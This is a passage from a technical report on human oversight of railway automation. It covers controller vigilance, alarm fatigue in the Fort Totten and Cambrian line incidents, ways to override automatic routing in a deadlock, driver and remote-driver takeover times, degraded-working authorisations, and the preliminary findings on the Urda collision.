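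That is reassuring about how often controllers look, but they can look at a screen without recognising a mistake on it. The team did not measure how long anyone took to notice an error. It also made every observation at the same time of day, so the results cannot show whether vigilance falls during a shift.

Traffic was almost the same in each of the three observations at a workstation, but the controllers' behaviour varied widely. Balfe and colleagues conclude that how much a controller monitors and intervenes depends more on the individual than on the workload. But one controller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened much more on one day than on the other, although trains ran smoothly on both days, so habit cannot be the whole explanation.

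The controllers also rated 19 statements about the software. On average they were neutral on whether they trusted it, though three strongly disagreed that they did. All of them agreed that it performed well in normal running, but their opinion of its performance during disruption was strongly negative. Overall, they relied on the software in some situations and doubted it in others, rather than trusting it blindly.

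The controllers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the software and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Those with the most quiet time were more likely to assume the software was right when they were unsure about a routing decision. This tendency could matter in a deadlock, because a controller might well be unsure about sending E2 into P but let the software go ahead.

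The evidence for these links is modest. The analysis covered 19 controllers and made 57 comparisons between high and low groups, one for each of three activities on each of 19 statements. Nine were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and about three would be expected by chance. None of the nine concerned monitoring, so the study does not show that controllers who trust the software more watch it less. Nobody checked whether the software was right when controllers left it alone.

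### When a quiet period ends

A simulator experiment by Balfe and colleagues gives a better view of low workload. It compared manual working, auto-routes and full automatic route setting. Six experienced controllers from a large London control centre each worked the same half-hour of traffic three times, once with each arrangement, in varying order. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

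| Arrangement | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Full automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Full automation kept workload lowest throughout and produced the best average score, but workload also rose most sharply under it, roughly doubling after the platform closed. With full automation, controllers spent an average of six minutes in every 15 sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds in manual working. After the closure, they monitored about as actively as they did under the other two arrangements. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the jump in workload partly reflects the mental effort of catching up with the traffic.

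The controllers caught up because somebody told them that the situation had changed. Nobody announces a deadlock, so the experiment shows how hard people work once they know about a problem, but not how soon they would notice it. The controllers also had only 15 minutes of quiet running before the closure, whereas a real shift can include hours of it. The score covers the whole half-hour, so it cannot show which arrangement worked best during the disruption alone.

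### The alarms before the Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collision to a fault in train detection, not to a routing error. The case is relevant because the fault had been present for five days on a line that controllers were watching, and the control room was receiving thousands of alarms about track circuits.

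A track circuit detects trains by sending an electrical signal through a length of rail. A train's wheels divert the signal, and when it no longer reaches the receiver, the system treats the track as occupied. Near Fort Totten, faulty electronics generated a stray signal that the receiver accepted as the real one, so the track appeared empty even when a train was on it. After technicians replaced a component and adjusted the circuit on 17 June, it missed almost every train.

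Most trains ran on to the next circuit, which detected them normally. On 22 June, a slow-moving train lost its speed commands and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty circuit. The protection system had also signalled the train behind it to stop, but after 39 seconds it allowed that train to run at 55 mph. The two trains collided about 48 seconds later.

The control room software compared the reports from neighbouring track circuits and raised an alarm when they were inconsistent. About 5,000 alarms a week were for track that appeared occupied when no train was there, and about 3,000 were for track that appeared empty when a train should have been on it. About 100 of the network's 3,000 track circuits caused most of these alarms.

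The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, had classed both types of alarm as minor because there were so many. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The software also created more than 1,000 false trains a week. To clear them, it removed any train from the display, without an alarm, after all signs of it had been missing for 30 seconds. This rule could also remove a real train that the track circuits had stopped detecting.

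Together, the two types of alarm averaged one every 76 seconds, day and night, across three control consoles. *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* reproduces the NTSB's finding that, because of the design of the display system and the number of track-circuit alarms, controllers could not have been expected to know of the coming collision or to warn either operator.

WMATA had designed the system so that these alarms would disappear even if no one responded. Even a fresh and attentive controller would have had to pick out one dangerous fault from thousands of similar alarms, with less than a minute left once the second train began to accelerate. Alarm fatigue can be expected to cause this kind of failure, but the evidence does not show that tired or indifferent controllers caused this one.

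Other staff noticed signs of trouble within hours, but nobody recognised the danger in the five days before the collision. The crew that replaced the component on 17 June saw the circuit switching between occupied and empty with no train there, and reported it to the maintenance desk, which opened a work order. A second crew saw the same thing the next day. They did not know about the work order, and they did not report the fault because it seemed to clear while they were investigating. Train operators briefly lost their speed commands as they crossed the circuit, but none reported it because this was so common on Metrorail. The control room learned of the collision from a loss of electric power on the display and a radio call from the operator of the train that was hit.

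A similar fault had lasted far longer near Rosslyn, another Metrorail station, where a track circuit nearly caused two collisions in 2005. Records later showed that the circuit had failed from time to time since at least 1988, the earliest year for which data survived. After Fort Totten, WMATA engineers began searching the stored data twice a day for trains that had disappeared. This search can find a faulty circuit within a day, but only after the circuit has missed a train.

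### How reliable an alarm has to be

Balfe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of automated diagnosis in general, in which Wickens and Dixon found that automation less than 70 per cent reliable was worse than no automation.

A deadlock check could easily meet a standard for overall reliability and still overwhelm controllers with false warnings. A check that wrongly flags one in 100 safe decisions is right about 99 per cent of the time, but nearly all its warnings would be false because dangerous decisions are so rare. The share of warnings that need action and the number a controller receives each hour are therefore more useful measures of alarm fatigue than overall reliability.

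### The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how seven temporary speed restrictions disappeared from the signalling system on the Cambrian line in Wales in October 2017. No alarm sounded, and the display showed that everything was in order. The line uses ETCS, which sends speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab and enforces them. All seven restrictions were near level crossings, where trains had to slow down to give people enough time to see them and cross.

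| Time | Event | Time since the error |
|---|---|---|
| About 23:10, 19 October | The signalling computer restarts and does not reload the restrictions | 0 |
| About 23:19 | Control-room staff allow normal working to resume | 9 minutes |
| 07:17, 20 October | Passenger services begin for the day | About 8 hours |
| About 10:02 | The fourth train runs at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction, and its driver then reports the fault | Nearly 11 hours |
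| About 11:51 | After several failed attempts to reload the data, a technician calls the supplier | Nearly 13 hours |
| 15:50 | Normal working resumes | Nearly 17 hours |

Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Before letting trains run normally after one, controllers had to compare the restrictions on their display with a printed list. The two matched that night because the display still showed the restrictions from before the restart, marked with green flags as if they were in force. The part of the program that should have reloaded the restrictions also updated the display, so when it failed, the display stayed the same.

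This problem differs from the four in the table. The check depended on the software it was meant to check, so even a rested, sceptical controller with no other alarms would have made the same comparison and got the same result. One clue was that the flags all reappeared at once, instead of one at a time as they did after a normal restart, but the procedure did not require anyone to watch them. Another was an error message that appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. RAIB doubts that staff would have understood the message, since neither their training nor the manual covered it.

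The drivers separately received weekly notices listing the restrictions and had to report any that were missing from the cab display. The first three drivers that morning reported nothing. RAIB observes that railway staff rely heavily on the speeds ETCS gives them and that this may override what they remember from the notices. This resembles excessive trust, although the drivers had good reason to rely on a system designed to the highest safety level.

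The fourth driver raised the problem in a conversation with the controller, according to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). Most of the 11 hours before that call passed overnight, when no passenger trains were running. The call came 2 hours 45 minutes after the morning service started.

A driver could notice a deadlock before the controller does. If the timetable shows that train E2 should meet only one other train at P, its driver may ask why E2 is still standing there. The question is useful because it does not depend on the routing software or the control-room display.

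After the incident, the control centre first required staff to re-enter the restrictions by hand after each restart and send a test train over the line. It later replaced these steps with a second restart and a check against a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also began checking every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. RAIB recommended a technical solution so that controllers would not need to verify reloaded data. The Office of Rail and Road has since closed two of the five recommendations, according to its letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

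### More work and less trust in a Dutch simulation

Automation can also take up controllers' attention by adding to their work. Dressler and colleagues report a simulation of the busy line between Hoofddorp and Weesp, which includes Schiphol Airport station. It ran for seven days with 26 staff: 13 traffic controllers, who set routes; six network controllers, who replan and cancel trains; and seven drivers. A full team had two traffic controllers, a network controller and a driver.

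Each team worked through two scenarios with conventional driving and then repeated both with every train under ATO at GoA2. In the first scenario, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late. In the second, trains ran normally for 10 minutes before police held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each run.

| Scenario and role | Average workload without ATO | Average workload with ATO |
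|---|---|---|
| Delays, traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delays, network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption, traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption, network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. Average trust in automation, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.5 before the first run to 3.2 after the last, which was narrowly significant.

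Automatic train operation (ATO) gave the controllers more work because it did not fit the way they worked. Dutch traffic controllers normally deal with a small delay by changing when a route will be set, without changing the planned times. An ATO train follows the planned times, so the network controller had to change the plan. The traffic management system did not help find or resolve conflicts. Both groups of controllers judged this version unacceptable for operational use.

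Traffic controllers also doubted the data that ATO would depend on. They said they occasionally found errors in the published plan, such as a train scheduled to run at 100 km/h with vehicles limited to 80 km/h. At present a person can spot and correct such a mistake, but the controllers wondered how ATO would handle it.

The order of the runs makes the workload results harder to interpret. The ATO runs always came second, in the afternoon, and repeated the morning's scenarios. Participants said that knowing the scenarios made the later runs easier, which should have reduced their workload, so the real effect of ATO could be larger than measured. But fatigue, software faults and unfamiliar functions could have increased the afternoon workload. Only five of the 13 traffic controllers and none of the network controllers already knew the area. Some questionnaires were also missing, and 13 traffic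 controllers gave ratings for the delay scenario without ATO but only nine with it.

The simulation automated the driving, not the choice of routes, and technical limits prevented the team from including an emergency. Faults in the simulator sometimes interrupted the runs, so Dressler and colleagues did not analyse the system logs for task performance, and their report does not analyse the recordings or telephone logs either. The study therefore reports how much harder the work felt and how much trust fell, but not how long controllers took to notice an error or override the automation.

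## Overriding the automation and handing control to people

Once the controller sees that the trains at P and Q are blocking each other, the most urgent job is to keep the software from sending more trains. Every override acts on only part of the system. The software may still request routes after a command stops the trains, and stopping the software does not stop a train that already has a route.

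### What each override leaves running

The controller can hold trains, suspend automatic routing and cancel routes from the control room. The measures in the last three rows of the table put a person in charge of driving one train.

| Override | What it stops | What it leaves running | Built-in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one train | That train, at its next signal or platform | Routing and driving of all other trains | Braking time, and longer if the train already has a route past the signal |
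| Withdraw one train from automatic routing | New route requests for that train | Its existing route, and requests for all other trains | Almost none |
| Suspend automatic routing in an area | New requests for every train there | Existing routes, moving trains and the routing in neighbouring areas | Almost none |
| Cancel a route | Permission to use one stretch of track | The software, which may request the route again | Often minutes, if a train is approaching |
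| Stop all trains | All movement in the area | Route requests, unless the controller also suspends them | Braking time, then a separate restart for each train |
| Disengage ATO in the cab | Automatic driving of one train | Routing, automatic protection and all other trains | Seconds |
| Drive the train remotely | Automatic driving of one train | Routing, automatic protection and all other trains | Time to connect and check the train |
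| Send staff to an unattended train | Nothing until they arrive | Everything until they arrive | Travelling and walking time |

Suppose another eastbound train, E3, is standing at O with a free track beside it, and the interlocking has already granted it a route to the signal outside P. Withdrawing E2 from automatic routing achieves nothing, because E2 cannot move. Suspending automatic routing around all three loops keeps other trains from filling O, but E3 still has its route, so it leaves O and stops outside P, on the single track that E2 needs to reverse along. The controller therefore has to suspend automatic routing and then cancel E3's route. If the controller cancels the route first, the software might request it again straight away.

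Controllers in the Dutch simulation found that holding a train for more than a few minutes may also require changing its planned times, because ATO follows them.

Stopping every train is right when somebody is in danger, but it can make a deadlock harder to clear. Trains halt wherever they are, perhaps across the points at the end of a loop, and a train that could have left the area stays in it.

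### The wait for a cancelled route

When the controller cancels E3's route, the signal at O turns red at once, but the interlocking may keep the track beyond it locked, which is called approach locking. E3's driver may already have seen the signal at green and be unable to stop before it. If the interlocking released the track immediately, it could grant the same track to another train or move the points in front of E3. It therefore waits until it detects that the train has stopped, or until a timer has run long enough that the train must have stopped.

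The braking distance gives a minimum for the timer. A train that brakes evenly from speed $v$ and stops in distance $d$ takes

$$t = \frac{2d}{v}$$

because its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, a train that needs a kilometre to stop takes 120 seconds. The timer needs to allow for the driver's reaction as well. Until it runs out, the controller cannot set a route for E2 back to O, but can use the time to work out which trains are blocking which.

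ETCS can sometimes avoid the wait. The control centre proposes a shorter limit of authority, and the equipment on the train accepts it only if the train can still stop in time. If it accepts, the interlocking can release the track without running the timer.

### How quickly drivers respond to a failure

The most detailed figures for train drivers come from an American simulator in the 1990s. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, tested 12 people, nearly all of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After six hours of training, each drove a simulated high-speed train for three sessions of three hours. In one session they drove manually. In another, partial automation held a chosen speed and stopped the train at stations on command. In the third, an autopilot did all the driving and they watched for failures, much as a driver does at GoA2.

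Three kinds of failure occurred. In the first, the brakes slowly lost pressure, which showed on a gauge, and the participant had to press a button once. In the second, a motor lost power, which showed as a zero reading, and the participant had to cut the power and reset a circuit breaker. In the third, a car became stuck on a level crossing, and the participant had to brake. Response times were measured from the start of the failure to the correct action, so they include the time taken to notice the failure.

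| Failure | Manual | Partial automation | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure: mean (standard deviation) | 22.8 s (16.3) | 32.7 s (30.4) | 22.0 s (16.4) |
| Brake pressure: longest | 61.9 s | 119.2 s | 78.1 s |
| Motor: mean (standard deviation) | 11.4 s (15.1) | 20.1 s (29.5) | 12.7 s (10.6) |
| Motor: longest | 78.7 s | 122.6 s | 38.6 s |
| Car on crossing: mean (standard deviation) | 4.1 s (4.2) | 4.1 s (3.5) | 5.1 s (4.4) |
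| Car on crossing: longest | 14.8 s | 14.8 s | 17.4 s |

Response times to the brake and motor failures varied significantly more under partial automation than in the other two conditions. Lanzilotta and Sheridan suggest that participants who no longer had to hold the speed looked out of the window more and at the instruments less. For the car on the crossing, neither the average response times nor their spread differed significantly between conditions. Responses were not clearly slower with the autopilot, the condition closest to GoA2.

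That may be because the participants knew trouble was coming. Each had 18 failures in nine hours, or one every half hour on average, and earned bonus points for handling them well. An Australian experiment with rarer emergencies had a different result. *Level of automation*, by Spring, McIntosh and colleagues, describes how 40 students were trained to drive a simulated intercity train and how the researchers measured its distance from a hazard when the students began emergency braking. *Counteracting the negative effects of high levels of train automation*, by Spring, McIntosh and Baysari, reports that participants took longer to start braking under an autopilot than at any of three lower levels of automation, where they drove the train manually.

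Work with professional drivers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) supports the Australian result. *Remote Control of Automation* (Brandenburger, 2021) describes several laboratory studies at three grades of automation. Staff dealt with failures less well at intermediate grades, where the work was monotonous, than at high grades, where they took control of unattended trains remotely when something went wrong. A DLR graph that Köstlbacher, Jacob and Kahl (2021) reproduce in *Documentation and evaluation of GoA2 freight demonstrator test results* shows that drivers who had to brake immediately on a two-hour trip reacted more slowly at GoA2 than at GoA1.

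The DLR results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. The article from the European Union Agency for Railways compares the grades in a schematic graph, which gives no precise scores and omits performance at GoA3 because DLR had no comparable measure for it. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the slower reactions at GoA2, but the evidence is mixed. In *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017) tested 26 drivers in manual and automated modes and found that fatigue rose during a two-hour simulation but did not depend on automation. A later DLR comparison, also reproduced by Köstlbacher and colleagues, found that sleepiness rose more at GoA2 than at GoA3.

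Road researchers have much more data. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles about drivers taking over from automated cars. They cite a 2019 analysis of 520 cases in which study averages for takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from another 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Most people respond quickly but a few take much longer, so a system designed around the average would leave the slowest drivers too little time.

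These figures are of little use for understanding a deadlock, because a car driver has to control a moving vehicle on a road that is visible ahead, while the drivers at P are in stationary trains and cannot see what is standing at Q.

### Why a quick reaction is not enough

Takeover time depends on what counts as taking over. Liang and colleagues measure it from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a movement of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Other studies measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Neither method assesses whether the driver has understood the situation or chosen the right action.

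Even on the road, the danger can grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 2,031 takeovers in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 per cent of them, the minimum time to collision, assuming neither vehicle changed speed, was shorter in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. The takeover did not necessarily cause the extra danger, since the gap was already closing, but the driver's first action had not yet removed it.

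A controller can react to a deadlock minutes before understanding it. Suppose the controller suspends automatic routing five seconds after noticing the deadlock, which would be an excellent takeover time in a laboratory. If the controller hasn't noticed that E3 already has a route, E3 still leaves O and blocks E2's way back. To prevent this, the controller has to know where every nearby train is going, which routes the interlocking has already granted, and which track the recovery will need.

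A better test would therefore record when the controller first stops the situation from getting worse and when the controller can state a workable order of moves. Researchers could check that order with the deadlock-detection methods that Luteberget and others developed. None of the driver studies above measures anything equivalent.

### Remote driving in a Dutch trial

If a person can drive a stopped train from a control room, a railway without drivers on board does not need to send someone to it. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 92 remotely driven runs between June and September 2025. Drivers in Utrecht controlled a passenger train about 120 km away, on an 8 km route between Hengelo and Enschede, at up to 125 km/h. None had driven remotely before, and each had three training runs. A safety driver stayed on the train.

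The remote centre received control only if it had proved its identity, the connection was healthy and no driver on board had control. The safety driver could brake at any time with a lever in the cab, overriding the remote driver's commands. If the connection failed for two seconds, the train applied its full service brake until it stopped. The remote driver could resume once the connection had returned and the control lever was at zero, so that the train would not start unexpectedly.

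At 125 km/h, a train covers about 69 metres in those two seconds. At 20 km/h, a more likely speed during a recovery, it covers 11 metres. The pictures normally reached the remote driver after 150 to 200 milliseconds, with occasional delays of up to 1.2 seconds. The connection was good enough on most runs, but it failed repeatedly when 17,500 people attended a festival near the line and overloaded the mobile network. Several trainloads of stranded passengers using their phones might also slow the connection, so a railway that relies on remote driving during disruption would need reserved network capacity.

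The drivers quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but found it harder to judge speed and distance on a screen. Several reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and blamed the lack of physical sensation. When asked to stop at a sign, most stopped close to it, but some stopped more than 20 metres away. In a small side experiment, the safety driver recognised signals sooner than the remote driver did.

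The safety driver intervened twice, once when a remote driver missed a flashing yellow signal and once when another remote driver was approaching a red signal. In the second case, the remote driver had not consciously noticed an unusual yellow signal, and then mistook the red signal for another yellow. The cameras made red and yellow hard to tell apart. Braakman and colleagues also blame tiredness, unfamiliarity with the system and expectations from earlier runs. Such expectations are especially unhelpful in a deadlock, when trains make moves that are unusual for the route.

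The train also depended on the people around it. The remote drivers kept triggering an emergency brake by failing to press a button that showed they were alert, so the safety driver took over the button after the first day. The safety driver also fixed a jammed coupling by hand in a related test, and the supplier's engineers sometimes had to reset the connection. An unattended train would have had nobody on board to press the button or fix the coupling.

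The team measured stopping accuracy, interventions and video delay, but not how long a remote driver takes to gain control of a train that has stopped unexpectedly. Later tests in the same programme combined remote driving with more automation. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) describes remote driving with ATO at GoA2. In Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), the Utrecht centre monitored a train running at GoA4 and provided remote driving as a fallback. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) warns that remote driving does not always bring the expected benefits, because manually operated points can require additional staff or investment. If the only free siding has such points, someone has to go there to operate them, even if the train needs no driver on board.

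### Losing track of who is in control

Mode confusion occurs when people are mistaken about what the automation is doing and what they must do themselves. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* describes this risk for drivers who switch between GoA1 and GoA2. If the display does not make the change clear, a driver may wait for ATO to brake when it is no longer controlling the train. This confusion can contribute to trains passing red signals or derailing.

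Controllers face a similar risk because they can suspend automatic routing for either a train or an area. A controller might withdraw E2 from automatic routing and believe that the software has stopped routing trains towards O. The screen would look the same either way until another train entered the track the controller was keeping free. A display that marks each train and area as automatic or manual would reveal the mistake sooner.

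The confusion can also pass from one controller to the next. Suppose a controller keeps a track at O free for E2, then goes off shift before E2 moves. The track diagram shows that the track is empty but not why. The relief controller may see no reason to hold E3 and may turn automatic routing back on. The second maintenance crew at Fort Totten lacked information in a similar way.

A complete handover would cover which routing is suspended, which trains are waiting for an instruction, what permissions drivers already hold, and which tracks the plan needs. Blocking the free track in the control system would protect the plan even if the relief controller forgot part of it. The controller of the neighbouring area also needs to know, because the software there may keep sending trains towards O.

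### Losing the skill to take over

Automation can weaken the skills that people need when it fails. According to the ATO human factors report, drivers at GoA2 risk losing practice in controlling speed and using their route knowledge. Conversely, drivers trained mainly for ATO may forget how to use it if most of their trains still need manual driving.

A Swiss freight test shows why manual skill matters. Köstlbacher and colleagues report that drivers intervened 110 times during tests of a GoA2 freight train between Sion and Sierre, to prevent what they judged to be operational or safety problems. ETCS also triggered seven emergency brakings. The drivers intervened partly because ATO did not follow rules limiting the force a locomotive may apply while crossing points, where too much force can derail the train. They knew those rules well enough to step in, but a driver with less manual practice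 might not recognise the problem. Reversing a long freight train out of a loop also takes it over points.

The equivalent skill for controllers is planning by hand where trains will pass. Their routine interventions may not involve getting opposing trains past each other, and most will rarely, if ever, have practised this on a real deadlock.

Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich (2024), in *Automation in Railway*, recommend that drivers at GoA2 alternate between monitoring and manual driving during a shift. This would maintain their driving skills and their attention. It would not help controllers, who need their own practice at routing trains by hand.

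### One operator and several stopped trains

Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe a DLR design in which one remote operator is responsible for every automated train in an area and shares a wall-sized traffic display with the controllers. If a train stops because of a faulty door or animals on the track, the operator receives a request to take over. The operator checks the camera images, drives the train past the problem and returns it to automatic operation.

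The arrangement depends on the automation detecting its own limits and calling a person, a point Brandenburger also makes in the article from the European Union Agency for Railways. But the trains at P and Q have no fault to detect, so the operator might receive no request. The controller, or a deadlock check, would have to raise the alarm.

Once the operator knows, four trains need attention at once. If connecting to each train and checking its condition takes five minutes, the operator doesn't get to the fourth for 15 minutes. Starting with the train that has to move first saves time, but the operator needs the controller's diagnosis to know that this is E2. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich also warn that an operator who only waits for failures faces the same monotony as a driver at GoA2. They suggest adding other work, such as some of the controller's tasks, but during a deadlock the operator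 would then have to divide their time between that work and the trains.

### Two handovers minute by minute

The timelines below compare E2 at GoA2, with a driver in the cab, and at GoA4, with nobody on board and no remote driving. Both start when the controller notices the deadlock and end when somebody on E2 is ready to receive permission to move. All durations are assumptions. The two minutes for the cancelled route match the braking calculation above, without an allowance for the driver's reaction.

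| Step | Assumed duration | GoA2 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend automatic routing and cancel E3's route | 1 minute | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Wait for the cancelled route to release | 2 minutes | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Work out which trains block which | 5 minutes | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| Brief E2's driver, or call out a qualified person | 2 minutes | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| Switch from ATO to manual driving and confirm | 1 minute | 8–9 | – |
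| Travel by road to the nearest access point | 20 minutes | – | 8–28 |
| Walk 1 km beside the track at 4 km/h | 15 minutes | – | 28–43 |
| Board, open the driving console and confirm control | 5 minutes | – | 43–48 |

The GoA2 train is ready after 9 minutes and the GoA4 train after 48. Travelling and walking account for 35 minutes of the 39-minute difference. Another kilometre on foot would add 15 minutes. The differences between grades in the driver studies hardly matter here, because even a 20-second delay in switching out of ATO would be small by comparison.

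The person walking to E2 also needs protection from trains. An unattended train can start as soon as it receives authority to move, and it has no driver to see someone beside the track. The controller has to block the nearby tracks before the walk begins, and can do this while the person is still travelling to the site by road. When Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain shut down in 2014, staff had to reach stranded trains in a similar way.

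Remote driving could remove most of the difference. If an operator gained control of E2 within three minutes of the diagnosis, the GoA4 train would also be ready at minute 9. But if the controller called for staff only after ten minutes of failed attempts to connect, the staff would not be ready until minute 58. It would be safer to send somebody as soon as the controller suspends the routing, before the diagnosis is complete. That person would be ready at minute 43 and could turn back if the remote connection worked.

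## Authorising trains to move when automatic protection is unavailable

Once somebody is ready to drive E2, the controller can authorise it to move. But for an unusual move, the interlocking may have no route available, and automatic protection covers only some of the risks. The train then moves under degraded working, the fallback rules for running trains while part of the normal control or protection system is unavailable. The best-documented cases of degraded working are breakdowns of the protection system rather than deadlocks, but the controller similarly has to make sure that no other train is on the track or can get onto it.

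### Six checks before a train moves

Details differ between railways, but a safe authorisation goes through these checks in order:

1. The controller stops all traffic that could reach the affected track, including trains coming the other way, and suspends automatic routing there.
2. The controller locates every train, by asking each driver for the nearest signal or kilometre post and comparing the answer with the display.
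3. The controller establishes which protection still works, since that limits how fast a train may safely go.
4. The controller confirms that the track is clear as far as the place where the train will stop, and that the points are in the right position.
5. The controller states the authority: which train, where it is standing, which way it may go, how fast, and where it must stop.
6. The driver reads the authority back, the controller confirms or corrects it, and both record it. Only then does the train move.

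Traffic has to stop first because a moving train's reported position soon goes out of date. At 200 km/h, a train travels more than 3 km while the controller spends a minute talking to somebody else.

Suppose E2 has cleared P and W1 can take its track, but automatic protection is unavailable between Q and P. A complete authority might read: "W1, standing at the west end of Q: pass the signal at stop and go west on sight, at no more than 40 km/h. Stop at the signal outside P." If Q and P are 10 km apart, the trip takes 15 minutes at 40 km/h, compared with 10 minutes at 60 km/h.

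Reading back catches orders that the driver misheard or that reached the wrong driver, but not bad decisions. If the controller tells a driver to "resume normal running", the driver can repeat the order perfectly without either of them noticing a train ahead. Requiring the controller to name a stopping place in the authority at least makes them look at the track up to that place.

### Working out what protection remains

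A protection system can fail while the signals and the equipment that detects trains keep working. The remaining equipment determines which mistakes can still go uncorrected.

| What still works | What it can still do | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Lineside signals and automatic braking at signals | Brake a train that passes a stop signal, though perhaps too late at high speed | Slowing down after a warning signal |
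| Lineside signals only | Show the driver whether to stop | Seeing the signal and obeying it |
| Train detection only | Show the controller which track is occupied | Every permission to move, and stopping short of obstacles |
| None of these | Nothing | Also confirming that the last train has left the track complete |

The controller needs to ask about the train's onboard equipment as well as the track. If that equipment has failed, the driver may be relying on signals alone while every other train on the line has full protection.

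### Stop signals and running on sight

Railways differ in how much they rely on the controller's permission and how much on slow running. In Spain, controllers and drivers exchange numbered messages called *telefonemas*. CIAF, Spain's railway accident investigation commission, describes one such message in its report on a near-collision outside Madrid, *Informe final sobre el incidente ferroviario nº 0023/2011*. A controller used it to let a driver continue on sight as far as the next signal. After that, the driver could follow the lineside signals at up to 140 km/h, even with no working automatic protection on the train.

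Federal signalling regulations in the United States define "restricted speed" as a speed at which a train can stop within half the range of vision, and never more than 20 mph (32 km/h). Drivers need the dispatcher's permission to pass a stop signal that protects a junction or loop, but American rulebooks let them pass many ordinary signals between those places at restricted speed without asking. German rules limit running on sight to 40 km/h. ETCS relies on both the controller's formal instruction and the limits that the train's equipment enforces.

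The American "half" matters on single track. A train at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ after a reaction time $t$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of 3 seconds and braking of 0.5 m/s², that is about 157 metres. A driver who can see 200 metres ahead can therefore stop short of a stationary train. But if two trains approach each other at 40 km/h, they need 314 metres between them and will collide. If each driver has to be able to stop within half the 200 metres, neither may exceed about 31 km/h, and both trains stop in time.

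At high speed, a driver cannot expect to see an obstacle in time to stop, so the permission to move has to be right. Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, gives the stopping distance of a high-speed train as about 1 km from 150 km/h, at least 2 km from 200 km/h and 3 km from 250 km/h.

### The collision at Urda

On 28 October 2026, a protection system called LZB failed on part of the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville. LZB monitors the positions of trains and can brake them automatically. The failure affected six trains over about 63 km. A controller in Madrid then told the driver of a train run by Renfe, the state operator, to resume normal running, although a train run by Iryo, a private company, was standing about 25 km ahead. The Renfe train ran into the back of the Iryo train near Urda, in the province of Toledo. At least 69 people died and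 more than 200 were injured.

This was a failure of protection followed by a mistaken permission to move, not a routing error. Investigators have reported nothing to suggest that software chose a wrong route for either train.

All findings so far are preliminary. Spain's new accident investigation authority, AITAT, published its first note the day after the collision. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) reports that the note attributes the collision to a chain of failures, instructions and actions, with no barrier in operation that could have broken it. *Informe preliminar de la tragedia de Urda* (Rivero, Gómez and Arráez, 2026) reports that AITAT was keeping every hypothesis open. Investigators had not yet interviewed the drivers or analysed the trains' recorders (Euronews, *El primer informe técnico de Urda apunta a una "cadena" de fallos*, 2026).

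The timeline combines AITAT's note with ABC News' *Spain’s latest deadly train crash puts human error and systemic failure* (2026) and Sáiz-Pardo's reconstruction in *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:31 | LZB fails, and trains begin to run under lineside signals |
| 8:36 | A controller tells the Renfe train to resume normal running |
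| 8:43 | First clear record of the Renfe train moving |
| About 8:47 | Its average speed is 214 km/h |
| 8:51 | Its calculated speed near kilometre 111 is 236 km/h, then falls to 181 km/h |
| 8:53 | It hits the Iryo train at kilometre 118.8, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

The collision happened 17 minutes after the order, but the train was not moving for all of that time. In Sáiz-Pardo's reconstruction, the first recorded movement came about nine minutes before the impact. Some early reports, including Igea's, say the train travelled for the full 17 minutes.

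The distinction matters because the controller had about seven minutes to correct the order while the train was still standing. Even at 8:51, the train was nearly 8 km from the Iryo train and needed about 3 km to stop, so a clear order to brake would have worked for at least 15 of the 17 minutes.

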